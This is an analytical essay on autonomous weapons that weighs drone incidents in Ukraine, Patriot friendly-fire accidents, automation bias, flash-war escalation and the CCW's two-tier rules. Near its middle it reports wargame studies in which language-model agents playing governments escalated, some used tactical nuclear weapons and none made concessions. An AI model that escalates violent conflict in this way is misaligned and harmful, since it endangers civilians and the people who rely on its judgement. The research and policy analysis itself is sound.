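The earliest reported case is a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, which became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports, with the caveat "if confirmed", that drones in what their users called "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone-maker, who told reporters that "everything it sees will be killed", according to Tom's Hardware.

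Kokhanovskyy has a stake in autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. He also says that the drones in his story had no connection to anyone and sent back no video, so they could not have shown him whom they killed. Another drone or a soldier with binoculars could have watched, but it is unclear who did.

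The scholar writing in Salon says that Russia reportedly fielded its V2U drone in early 2025, and that Ukrainian analysts found a small computer for AI software in the drones they recovered. By late 2025 some of these drones no longer carried the external communications equipment that an operator would need. This is good evidence that nobody could have steered those drones in flight, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio could also fly to a fixed point entered before launch. Ukraine also has reasons to publicise Russian weapons that sound alarming, although that doesn't make its analysis wrong.

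The best-documented case, investigated by the New York Times, is an attack that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Russian operators launched about six drones, without a radio link, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

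The evidence here is better than in the Libyan case because investigators had the drones' computers. The software was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could see which objects the makers had trained it to attack. Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Several outlets have since covered the strike, but most relay the same investigation and so don't independently confirm it.

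People who accept these facts still disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Ruberry's (2026) headline is *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Hindustan Times says operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. But the scholar in Salon calls it a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting", because people had selected the petrol station and the software only picked the final aim point.

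Under the distinction that in den Bosch drew at the UN talks, the drone was using terminal guidance if its operators had picked that particular petrol station, even if the software decided which part of it to hit. If they had picked only an area and a category of object, such as fuel tanks, the drone selected its own target and was an autonomous weapon. The facts fit either description, because a petrol station is both a place one can mark on a map and an object one can attack. The second description seems closer, since the software was looking for a type of object and nobody could check what it found.

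Ukraine is moving in the same direction. The independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August. The tests are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's rule against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, unless a test counts as an exception or a person can still step in.

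Some reports of autonomy are about something other than choosing targets. In 2025 Firstpost relayed a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing and method of their strike among themselves. People had given them the target zone. Choosing when to attack a position is a smaller step toward autonomy than choosing what to attack.

### How common autonomous attacks are

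Campaigners and journalists have made broader claims, usually with less detail. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2026 of "growing reports" that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* mentioned alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but named no incident. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that campaigners say such weapons have been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza.

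These claims may be true, but they are much weaker evidence than a recovered drone. In Gaza, it is particularly easy to confuse autonomous weapons with Habsora, an Israeli system that only suggests targets to analysts. Evidence that people approve its suggestions too readily would not show that anyone has used an autonomous weapon there.

An Associated Press report of November 2026, carried by the American television station WFTV, is more cautious. It says that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have been used "in some select instances", but "widespread rollout hasn't happened". The caveat could be the activists' or the agency's, because the sentence opens with "Activists say". Either way, it is compatible with Human Rights Watch's account, since reports of deployment can grow while deployment remains rare. The scholar in Salon also thinks that drones with autonomous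 functions, most of which only help with guidance, are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have launched, and adds that no reliable count exists.

Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. In their 2026 CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the weapon, but later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". They don't explain the apparent contradiction, but the first statement seems to set a higher standard. By that standard, a weapon given a goal must plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike.

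The UN definition sets a much lower standard, which the Phalanx meets, or nearly meets, without planning anything. So a Ukrainian National Guard programmer can say in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that "we're not at full independent 'killer robot' level", and campaigners can reply that autonomous weapons are already in use. Both may be right. The lower standard is the relevant one for a law on AI, because a drone that can't plan a mission can still kill the wrong person.

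### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States plans to use many more of these systems. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the command will expand autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed forces, and that Hegseth thinks the usual way of buying weapons cannot keep up with the technology. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, will spend a year preparing for the command. The defence department plans to test systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat.

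New commands are rare. The American military has 11 combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that Hegseth said in October that each service would also set up its own component. The Autonomous Warfare Command is easily confused with a smaller command of almost the same name, which belongs to one regional headquarters, U.S. Southern Command, and is described in its *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

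Funding has grown quickly too. Bondar and Mande write that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that buys drones, began in late 2025 with 225 million dollars, and that its budget request for 2027 was roughly 54 billion, about 240 times as much.

None of this shows how many weapons will select their own targets. The phrase "autonomous and robotic" can include drones that people fly by remote control, and Hegseth spoke as much about cheap mass production as about machines making decisions. But an institution with a general in charge, its own career paths and a large budget will probably push for more autonomy where it works. Anyone drafting a rule that permits narrow systems should expect the number of narrow weapons to rise.

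### Too little time, or no contact

People often defend autonomous weapons by saying that humans are too slow. This is plainly true for the ship-defence gun, but for the drones in Ukraine it is true only of part of the attack.

Bondar reports that the video a pilot sees can lag by two to three seconds. A truck driving at 64 kilometres an hour covers between 36 and 53 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at the truck on the screen aims behind it. Software on board the drone reacts to the camera directly, which gives it a large advantage over a distant pilot, though part of that advantage comes from the slow link and not from slow human reflexes. Machines are also good at steering. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told Bondar that a computer could release a bomb during manoeuvres too quick for a human pilot, but the system it described was still in the laboratory.

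The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had to fly at least 14 kilometres, which takes more than five minutes even at an assumed speed of 150 kilometres an hour. A person with a video picture could have used some of that time to look at the petrol station and notice that people were nearby. The operators had no picture because the drones had no link. The anti-radar munition likewise spends most of its flight waiting for a radar to switch on, so reaction speed is hardly the reason to leave the operator out of choosing targets.

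Autonomy mainly lets these weapons keep working when they lose contact with their operators. Armies jam each other's radio signals, hills and buildings block them, and the curve of the Earth limits their range. According to the 2025 CSIS study, Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that has locked on to its target from further out can fly through the jammed zone without a pilot's control.

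Autonomy also reduces the number of people needed. A typical strike by one small drone occupies three to six people, Bondar and Mande write, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. Someone can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. To show what putting people in danger can require, Bondar and Mande also cite an American pilot rescue over Iran in April 2026 that needed 155 aircraft to recover a crew of two. This example supports keeping people out of the aircraft, which remote-controlled drones do just as well as autonomous ones.

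The distinction matters for deciding which weapons to allow. If a person had to approve each shot, the ship-defence gun would be useless against a fast missile, and the drone could not attack beyond the reach of its radio. The drone's lost range would be a real military loss, but a commander could sometimes make up for it with another relay, another route or a different weapon.

### Small models and narrow tasks

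The drone software that researchers have described is far less advanced than "superintelligence," which The Korea Times reports Hegseth named in his speech about the new command as one cause of cheap, precise strikes. Bondar found that Ukrainian companies prefer to train small models on small datasets, because such models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. Engineers must do this often, since each side keeps changing its camouflage and decoys.

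These systems are narrow. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drones had a set of objects to look for, and ZIR has a list of vehicle types and infantry. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match. He says it doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. Another expert in the article warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops.

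Narrow software also moves easily between civilian and military uses. The American company Skydio built its object tracking for consumer drones to follow athletes, and later adapted it for the military. Bondar writes that Skydio has shipped about a thousand drones to Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance. Under an AI law based only on scope, the software would have counted as narrow at both stages, although its use had changed from filming skiers to finding artillery.

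A general-purpose model would more likely appear first in the software that coordinates weapons than inside a drone, because that software can run on large computers far from the front. Ukraine's Delta system already combines drone video, satellite pictures and intelligence reports, and the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to handle decisions from detection to the choice of weapon, and they want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to include it. They describe this as a development to prepare for and do not say that a general-purpose model runs either system today.

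If an army did use a general-purpose model to choose targets, outsiders might find it hard to notice. The strongest evidence about Russian drones came from taking apart ones that had crashed. A drone that received its target from such a model at a distant headquarters could carry the same small recognition program as other drones, so anyone who examined the wreck would see a narrow weapon.

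## How can a weapon without general intelligence cause large-scale harm?

The weapons described so far can kill many people who are not lawful targets, even though they cannot plan a war and nobody expects them to stop a person from switching them off. They may mistake one thing for another, meet conditions their makers never tested, or act under supervisors who trust them too much. Opposing systems may react to each other too fast for anyone to step in. A small unit may be able to launch thousands of these weapons, and police forces, armed groups or criminals may get hold of them. The evidence is strongest for mistakes and poor supervision, which have already killed people, and weakest for rapid escalation, where it so far consists mainly of arguments and simulations. More general intelligence would probably reduce some of these dangers and increase others.

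### Mistakes when targets are rare

Suppose drones search an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. Their software detects 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. The drones attack 95 targets (95 percent of 100) and 99 other objects (1 percent of 9,900). More than half of the attacks are wrong, even though the software classified almost 99 percent of the objects correctly.

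Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent reduces the number of wrong attacks to about 10. The share of attacks that are wrong also depends on how common targets are, which better software cannot change.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | False-alarm rate | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 9% |
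| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 1 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | about half |

Software with a 1 percent false-alarm rate does well on a battlefield that civilians have left, where half the objects might be targets. But where only 10 objects in 10,000 are targets, even software with a 0.1 percent rate makes about as many wrong attacks as correct ones. Finding more of the targets hardly helps. If 100 of the 10,000 objects are targets, software with a 1 percent rate makes 99 wrong attacks whether it finds 95 of the targets or all 100.

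The example assumes that the software looks at each object once and that its errors are random. A drone that circles for an hour looks many times and has more chances to make a mistake, unless it needs several matches before it attacks. The example also leaves out what the drones hit by mistake, which could be a rock, a decoy or a family car.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot units, which are ground-based systems that shoot down aircraft and missiles, engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005 percent. The board added that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft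 millions of times, so the error rate per observation was probably even lower. But two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) called that rate unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory.

A system with more general knowledge of the world would probably raise fewer false alarms, since it might recognize that a man with a rifle is herding sheep. But if targets are rare enough, even a few false alarms in every 10,000 objects can outnumber the correct attacks.

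### Conditions that nobody tested

An error rate describes only the conditions in which someone measured it. Suppose a drone raises false alarms 0.1 percent of the time on a test range and 1 percent of the time in a town. In the example above, the mistaken attacks would rise from about 10 to 99, and the army might not find out until after the attacks.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot air-defense system, recounts asking an engineer at one of its main contractors where the rules for its automatic mode came from. The engineer said they came from Safeguard, a system that the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated only in a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is full of ambiguous objects,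 including friendly aircraft.

Hawley calls the Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or unclear situations. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots in automatic mode engaged Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war, but the Army came away with great confidence in the system.

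Generality should help most in unfamiliar conditions, since Aguirre's definition of it includes success at tasks a system wasn't specifically trained for. A weapon with broad knowledge might recognise a funeral procession even if its training data contained none. But such a weapon is harder to test. An army can test a ship-defence gun over open sea and then use it only there. More general weapons appeal to armies because they can send them to places where they haven't tested them. If armies respond to better software by using it in harder places, they may make as many mistakes as before.

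### Supervisors who trust the machine

Keeping a person in charge is an obvious remedy for both problems, and the 2003 shootdowns are instructive because the Patriot already had people in charge. The system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software had labelled the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's equipment then sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely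 because a power failure had disabled its transponder without warning the crew. The Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The inquiry found many causes besides the transponder:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.
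- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

The inquiry also concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official American account, attributes the misidentification to the transponder and reports that investigators found no negligence. The two accounts are compatible, but the British one better explains why a single fault in the aircraft was enough to kill its crew.

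Commanders responded by switching launchers to standby, so that a unit in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave people another chance to check before each shot. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed when electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare to fire. He did not know, or had forgotten, that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire by itself. An interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker, and destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

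An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, didn't blame the operators either.

In a 2007 study, Hawley traces both accidents to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, but developers did not fully correct this and the crews' training never included the warnings. The crews practised routines more than judgement. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unjustified reliance on the machine's recommendations. He had an interest in this conclusion because he had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the British inquiry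 and the Defense Science Board also criticised the Army for training its operators to trust the system too much.

As a remedy, the board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley agrees that people should make the final decisions but doubts that they can supervise such a system reliably. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would involve.

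By most definitions, the attack on the Tornado was not autonomous, because the crew launched the missile. A law that restricts only weapons that fire without human approval would therefore have allowed it.

It is unclear whether generality would make supervision better or worse. A more capable system could report when it is uncertain and explain why. But it would also make fewer obvious mistakes, so its operators would have less reason to check its recommendations. The Patriot's operators trusted a machine that could only show them a symbol on a screen, and a system that could justify its recommendations in fluent English might persuade them even more easily.

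### Two fast systems facing each other

Autonomous weapons can react to one another faster than people can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs respond to each other's sales and prices collapse before anyone understands why. Some writers call the military version a "flash war". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which national leaders show toughness during negotiations by tightening their defence policies and coding them directly into their drones. One side crosses a boundary, the other side's drones respond automatically, and that response crosses another boundary.

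A simple model shows when this would escalate. Suppose one side's system fires a single shot by mistake, and each side's rule is to answer with 1.5 times as many shots as it has just received. The tenth reply would be about 58 shots (1.5 to the tenth power). If each reply takes 30 seconds, the exchange reaches that level in five minutes. If officers spend six hours considering each reply, it takes two and a half days, which leaves time to contact the other side. If each side instead answers with half as many shots as it received, the exchange dies out at any speed. Speed is dangerous only if the rules also favour larger responses, or if each side misreads what the other is doing.

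None of this requires general intelligence, and it could happen even if the systems follow their rules perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that escalation could come from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without an AI deciding to start a war.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report published by the American research institute RAND, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues used a wargame and found that decisions at machine speed could lead to inadvertent escalation. They recommended more wargames and an assessment of how escalatory each new system might be. A wargame can show that war could plausibly start this way, but not how often it would.

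Other wargames suggest that removing people from the equipment calms a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft can't. Participants in nearly identical games faced the same shootdown, but some were told that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, according to his article for War on the Rocks. The players were senior officers, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave. No team proposed a retaliatory strike when the aircraft was a drone, but every team chose to retaliate when it had a crew.

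The contrast is striking, but it concerns remotely piloted drones and officers who had time to think. The argument about flash wars is that officers would have no such time. Lin-Greenberg's results are more relevant to a slow crisis, in which losing a machine might anger a government less than losing a pilot.

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) summarises, AI agents based on general-purpose language models ran eight simulated countries. All five of the models in the study escalated in some form, even when the scenario began neutrally and peaceful options were available. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. The models included GPT-4 and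 Claude 2, which are now old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games but never began an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that the simulation randomly escalated. None of the models made even a symbolic concession when they were losing.

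These experiments provide little evidence about whether two loitering munitions could start a war, because the models were playing governments. They are relevant to whether more generality would solve the problem. A general system could in principle recognise a stray shot as an accident, which a fixed rule cannot do. But it could also have far more ways to escalate than a weapon that can only shoot, and the models in these simulations did not reliably use their broader understanding to de-escalate.

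There is also reason to think that a flash war might stay small. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability fundamentally depends on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident that it could retaliate has less reason to rush after a clash between drones. This would not help the people living where the clash happened, but it weakens the claim that a border incident would quickly become a nuclear war.

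### Large attacks by small crews

Each piloted drone in Ukraine needs three to six people. At that rate, an army would need 3,000 to 6,000 people to fly 1,000 drones at once. If the drones select their own targets, a much smaller group could prepare and launch them. People must still build, transport and charge the drones, but factories already make them in the millions, and trained crews may be harder to find than drones.

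Using more weapons also multiplies mistakes. Suppose an army launches 1,000 single-use drones, each of which attacks the first match it finds, in an area where 1 percent of objects are targets and 1 percent of the other objects trigger a false alarm. About half of the drones would attack the wrong thing. Human crews make mistakes too, but their mistakes differ, and a commander who hears about the first few can warn the other crews. The drones all run the same program, so they share its flaws, and nobody can call them back if they carry no radio.

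The political effects of autonomous weapons may matter even more than their accuracy. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. Autonomous weapons put fewer of those soldiers at risk. A strong country could then attack a weak one with less opposition at home, and countries of similar strength could drift into small conflicts that later grow. The weaker side, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination. This argument doesn't depend on bad software, because the paper assumes that the weapons cause no more civilian casualties than soldiers do, which it considers optimistic. Better software makes the problem worse, because it lets armies replace more soldiers.

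They also warn about governments using such weapons at home. A government that replaces soldiers with machines depends less on people who might refuse an order, and having fewer people present makes it easier to hide war crimes from journalists and the public.

Some of this has empirical support. Lin-Greenberg describes an emerging consensus among scholars that drones make countries more willing to start conflicts because nobody on their own side risks being killed. But this research is mostly about remotely piloted drones, and it doesn't show how many more wars autonomous weapons would cause.

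Generality would make the problem of scale worse. Narrow drones remove the need for a pilot, but people still choose the area, schedule the flights and interpret the results. A general-purpose system could take over much of that work. The *Taxonomy* describes hypothetical fleets of tens of millions of drones whose control passes almost entirely to AI because people can't coordinate so many machines. No country is close to that, but the scenario illustrates how a large fleet of narrow weapons could create demand for a general system to run it.

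### Police, armed groups and criminals

The ICRC warns that if states develop autonomous weapons that target people, police and security forces may use them as well as armies. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A drone that attacks whoever matches its target profile cannot first warn the person and wait to see whether they calm down. The ICRC also expects that armed groups could acquire or modify these weapons and that criminals or terrorists might use them, as has happened with other weapons.

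This is a forecast based on experience with other weapons, since the ICRC's paper gives no example of an autonomous weapon in the hands of police or criminals. The technology is spreading among states, though. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, and say that the specifications of at least 14 models suggest they can track and attack individual people without an operator. Specifications don't prove that anyone has used a weapon this way, and the researchers complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about it.

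It argues that attempts to restrict the hardware and software are futile, because the same cameras, chips and recognition programs have civilian uses. Narrowness also makes these weapons harder to control. A small recognition program runs on a cheap chip, and an armed group can copy it without a data centre, whereas the largest general models need expensive computers that governments can monitor. Strict rules that applied only to general AI would therefore exempt the kind of weapon that spreads most easily.

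### The case for autonomous weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons mainly claim that machines will make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened soldiers, that some defences work only if they are automatic, and that fewer soldiers will die. The claim about automatic defences has the best evidence.

In 2003 the Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board conservatively counted eight of these engagements as successes and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board conceded that the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight, but still thought they were somewhat demanding targets. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, agrees that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and quick for people to approve each step.

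The aftermath of the F/A-18 shootdown also shows the danger of a strict ban on automatic fire. The Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that getting permission usually takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas the Patriots were protecting. If it had, a rule that might have saved the F/A-18's pilot could have led to many more deaths.

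The claim about mistakes is plausible but harder to establish, though people certainly make terrible ones. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s during an Iranian attack, though all six crew members ejected safely. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, says that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot mistook all three for enemies. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said that most people suspected a Patriot instead. If the Journal's sources are right, one pilot shot down more friendly aircraft in a single incident than American Patriot units did in the whole invasion of Iraq.

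The same magazine cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20 percent of wartime casualties. A machine also has no life to protect. The Tornado's crew died because the soldiers in the battery thought a missile was about to hit them. If they had waited a little longer, the software would probably have corrected its mistake. A battery with nobody inside could wait, because it would risk only equipment.

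The arithmetic of rare targets doesn't refute this argument, because it applies to people too. If frightened soldiers wrongly attack 2 percent of civilian objects and a machine attacks 1 percent, the machine halves the number of wrong attacks, from 198 to 99 in the earlier example. The relevant comparison is between soldiers and machines doing the same task in the same place. Cases of human error show that soldiers perform badly in some situations, but they don't establish that machines would do better, especially at judgements such as whether someone is surrendering. A ship gun's ability to distinguish missiles from airliners is also poor evidence that a drone can distinguish fighters from farmers.

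Replacing soldiers with machines would almost certainly reduce soldiers' deaths in any given battle. But over many years, the death toll also depends on the number of wars. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but made wars twice as common, the total would stay the same. Lin-Greenberg finds that drones make conflicts easier to start but less likely to escalate. Nobody knows which effect would be larger for weapons that select their own targets.

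### Harm without loss of control

None of the harms so far have involved loss of control in Aguirre's sense. The Patriot killed three allied airmen while following its rules, and it stopped firing when the Air Force wanted it to. The harm came from people giving a machine rules that did not fit the situation and then trusting it.

A flash war would be closer to what Aguirre fears, because for a few minutes nobody could stop it. But each weapon would still follow its rules, and the danger would come from how the two interact. Aguirre's strict liability would not apply to either maker, since both weapons are narrow. Testing each side's weapon separately might not reveal the danger, since the other side's rules are secret.

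Aguirre's criterion targets loss of control, so it would help with only one of these dangers, the temptation to put a general-purpose AI in command of a huge fleet. It would do almost nothing about false alarms, untested conditions, careless supervision or the spread of cheap weapons.

How much this matters depends partly on the size of the harm. Aguirre presumably makes an exception for virology systems because a pandemic could kill millions. A single drone that misidentifies its target could kill a few people, and a fleet of them could kill thousands. Killing as many people as a pandemic would probably take either enormous numbers of weapons or a clash that grew into a nuclear war, and the evidence for both is speculative. But in any other industry, a product that could kill thousands of bystanders would face strict rules, whether or not it had general intelligence.

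## How does the two-tier approach sort autonomous weapons?

The two-tier approach prohibits autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, and any use whose effects the people responsible cannot anticipate and limit. It permits the rest, subject to limits on such things as targets, area and time. The set of elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 would not ban any of the five example systems outright, because each could be lawful somewhere. The ICRC would ban the person-seeking drone everywhere, and its rules would rarely permit a weapon run by a general-purpose model.

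### Where the approach came from

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons combined bans with limits long before anyone proposed rules for autonomous weapons. Its full title mentions "Prohibitions or Restrictions", and its protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and requires armies to take precautions with other lasers. That ban came before blinding lasers were in wide use, and the ICRC wants states to act just as early on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026).

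Autonomous weapons are harder to ban as a category than blinding lasers. A former member of the American delegation explains in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that a blinding laser is one kind of weapon with one purpose, whereas autonomy is a set of capabilities that many weapons can have. A ban on the whole category would cover ship-defence guns as well as drones that hunt people.

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. States would regulate the others by restricting their targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of their use, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring people to supervise them and be able to step in.

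Many governments accepted this structure but not the ICRC's choice of bans. Reuters (2026) described the Geneva talks as being about banning weapons that do not comply with existing law while regulating others. At the meeting on 3 September, the Swiss delegate judged the draft partly by whether it kept "the essential logic of the two-tier approach" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). The American delegate said his government was applying much the same tests and that the draft did well on this test. Russia joined the consensus too, but it sees no convincing argument for any new prohibition or restriction.

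The United States and the ICRC can both endorse the two-tier structure, even though the ICRC wants to ban weapons that are currently legal. A government's support for two tiers therefore shows little about what it would prohibit.

### Deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon

The two-tier approach starts with a working definition of the weapons its rules cover, which diplomats call the characterization. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator stepping in.

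In den Bosch's test of what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, applies to every part of this, including the loss of life. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. So a gun built to shoot down uncrewed missiles counts if it could also kill a pilot, as the Patriot did. A device that could only entangle small drones in a net would presumably not count. The paragraph also contains the exclusion for targets that people have chosen themselves.

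Sari calls this wording a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the earlier drafts, but the two could well be "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids terms they understood differently, which Sari doubts.

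Sari's objection matters most for networks. One sensor might notice a vehicle, a computer elsewhere might classify it and a third unit might fire, and each might play a different role in the next attack. Nobody could then say in advance which machines make up the autonomous weapon. He adds that the definition depends on what a system can do, so a sensor might count as a component merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires for new weapons. He does not think a wide definition is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether delegates intended one.

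A wide definition is less of a problem if the consequences of falling inside it are modest. Some delegates made this argument in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, pointing out that a broad definition does not prohibit everything it covers. The looser wording also has the advantage that it could cover a general-purpose model that chooses targets for simple drones from a distant headquarters, because the model and the drones operate together. The system would fall outside the definition if an officer decided on each target.

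### What the rules prohibit

The version of 18 December 2025 is the best guide to how the prohibitions work. Delegates had provisionally agreed on it, on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was. GGE on LAWS prohibited three kinds of use:

- any use of an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason;
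- the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit, as IHL requires in the circumstances;
- attacks on civilians or civilian objects.

The rule about a weapon's nature probably excludes very few autonomous weapons. A drone that attacked the first warm object it detected would be inherently indiscriminate. But a weapon passes if an army could use it lawfully in some realistic situation, and almost any weapon that can recognise a tank could be used lawfully in an empty desert.

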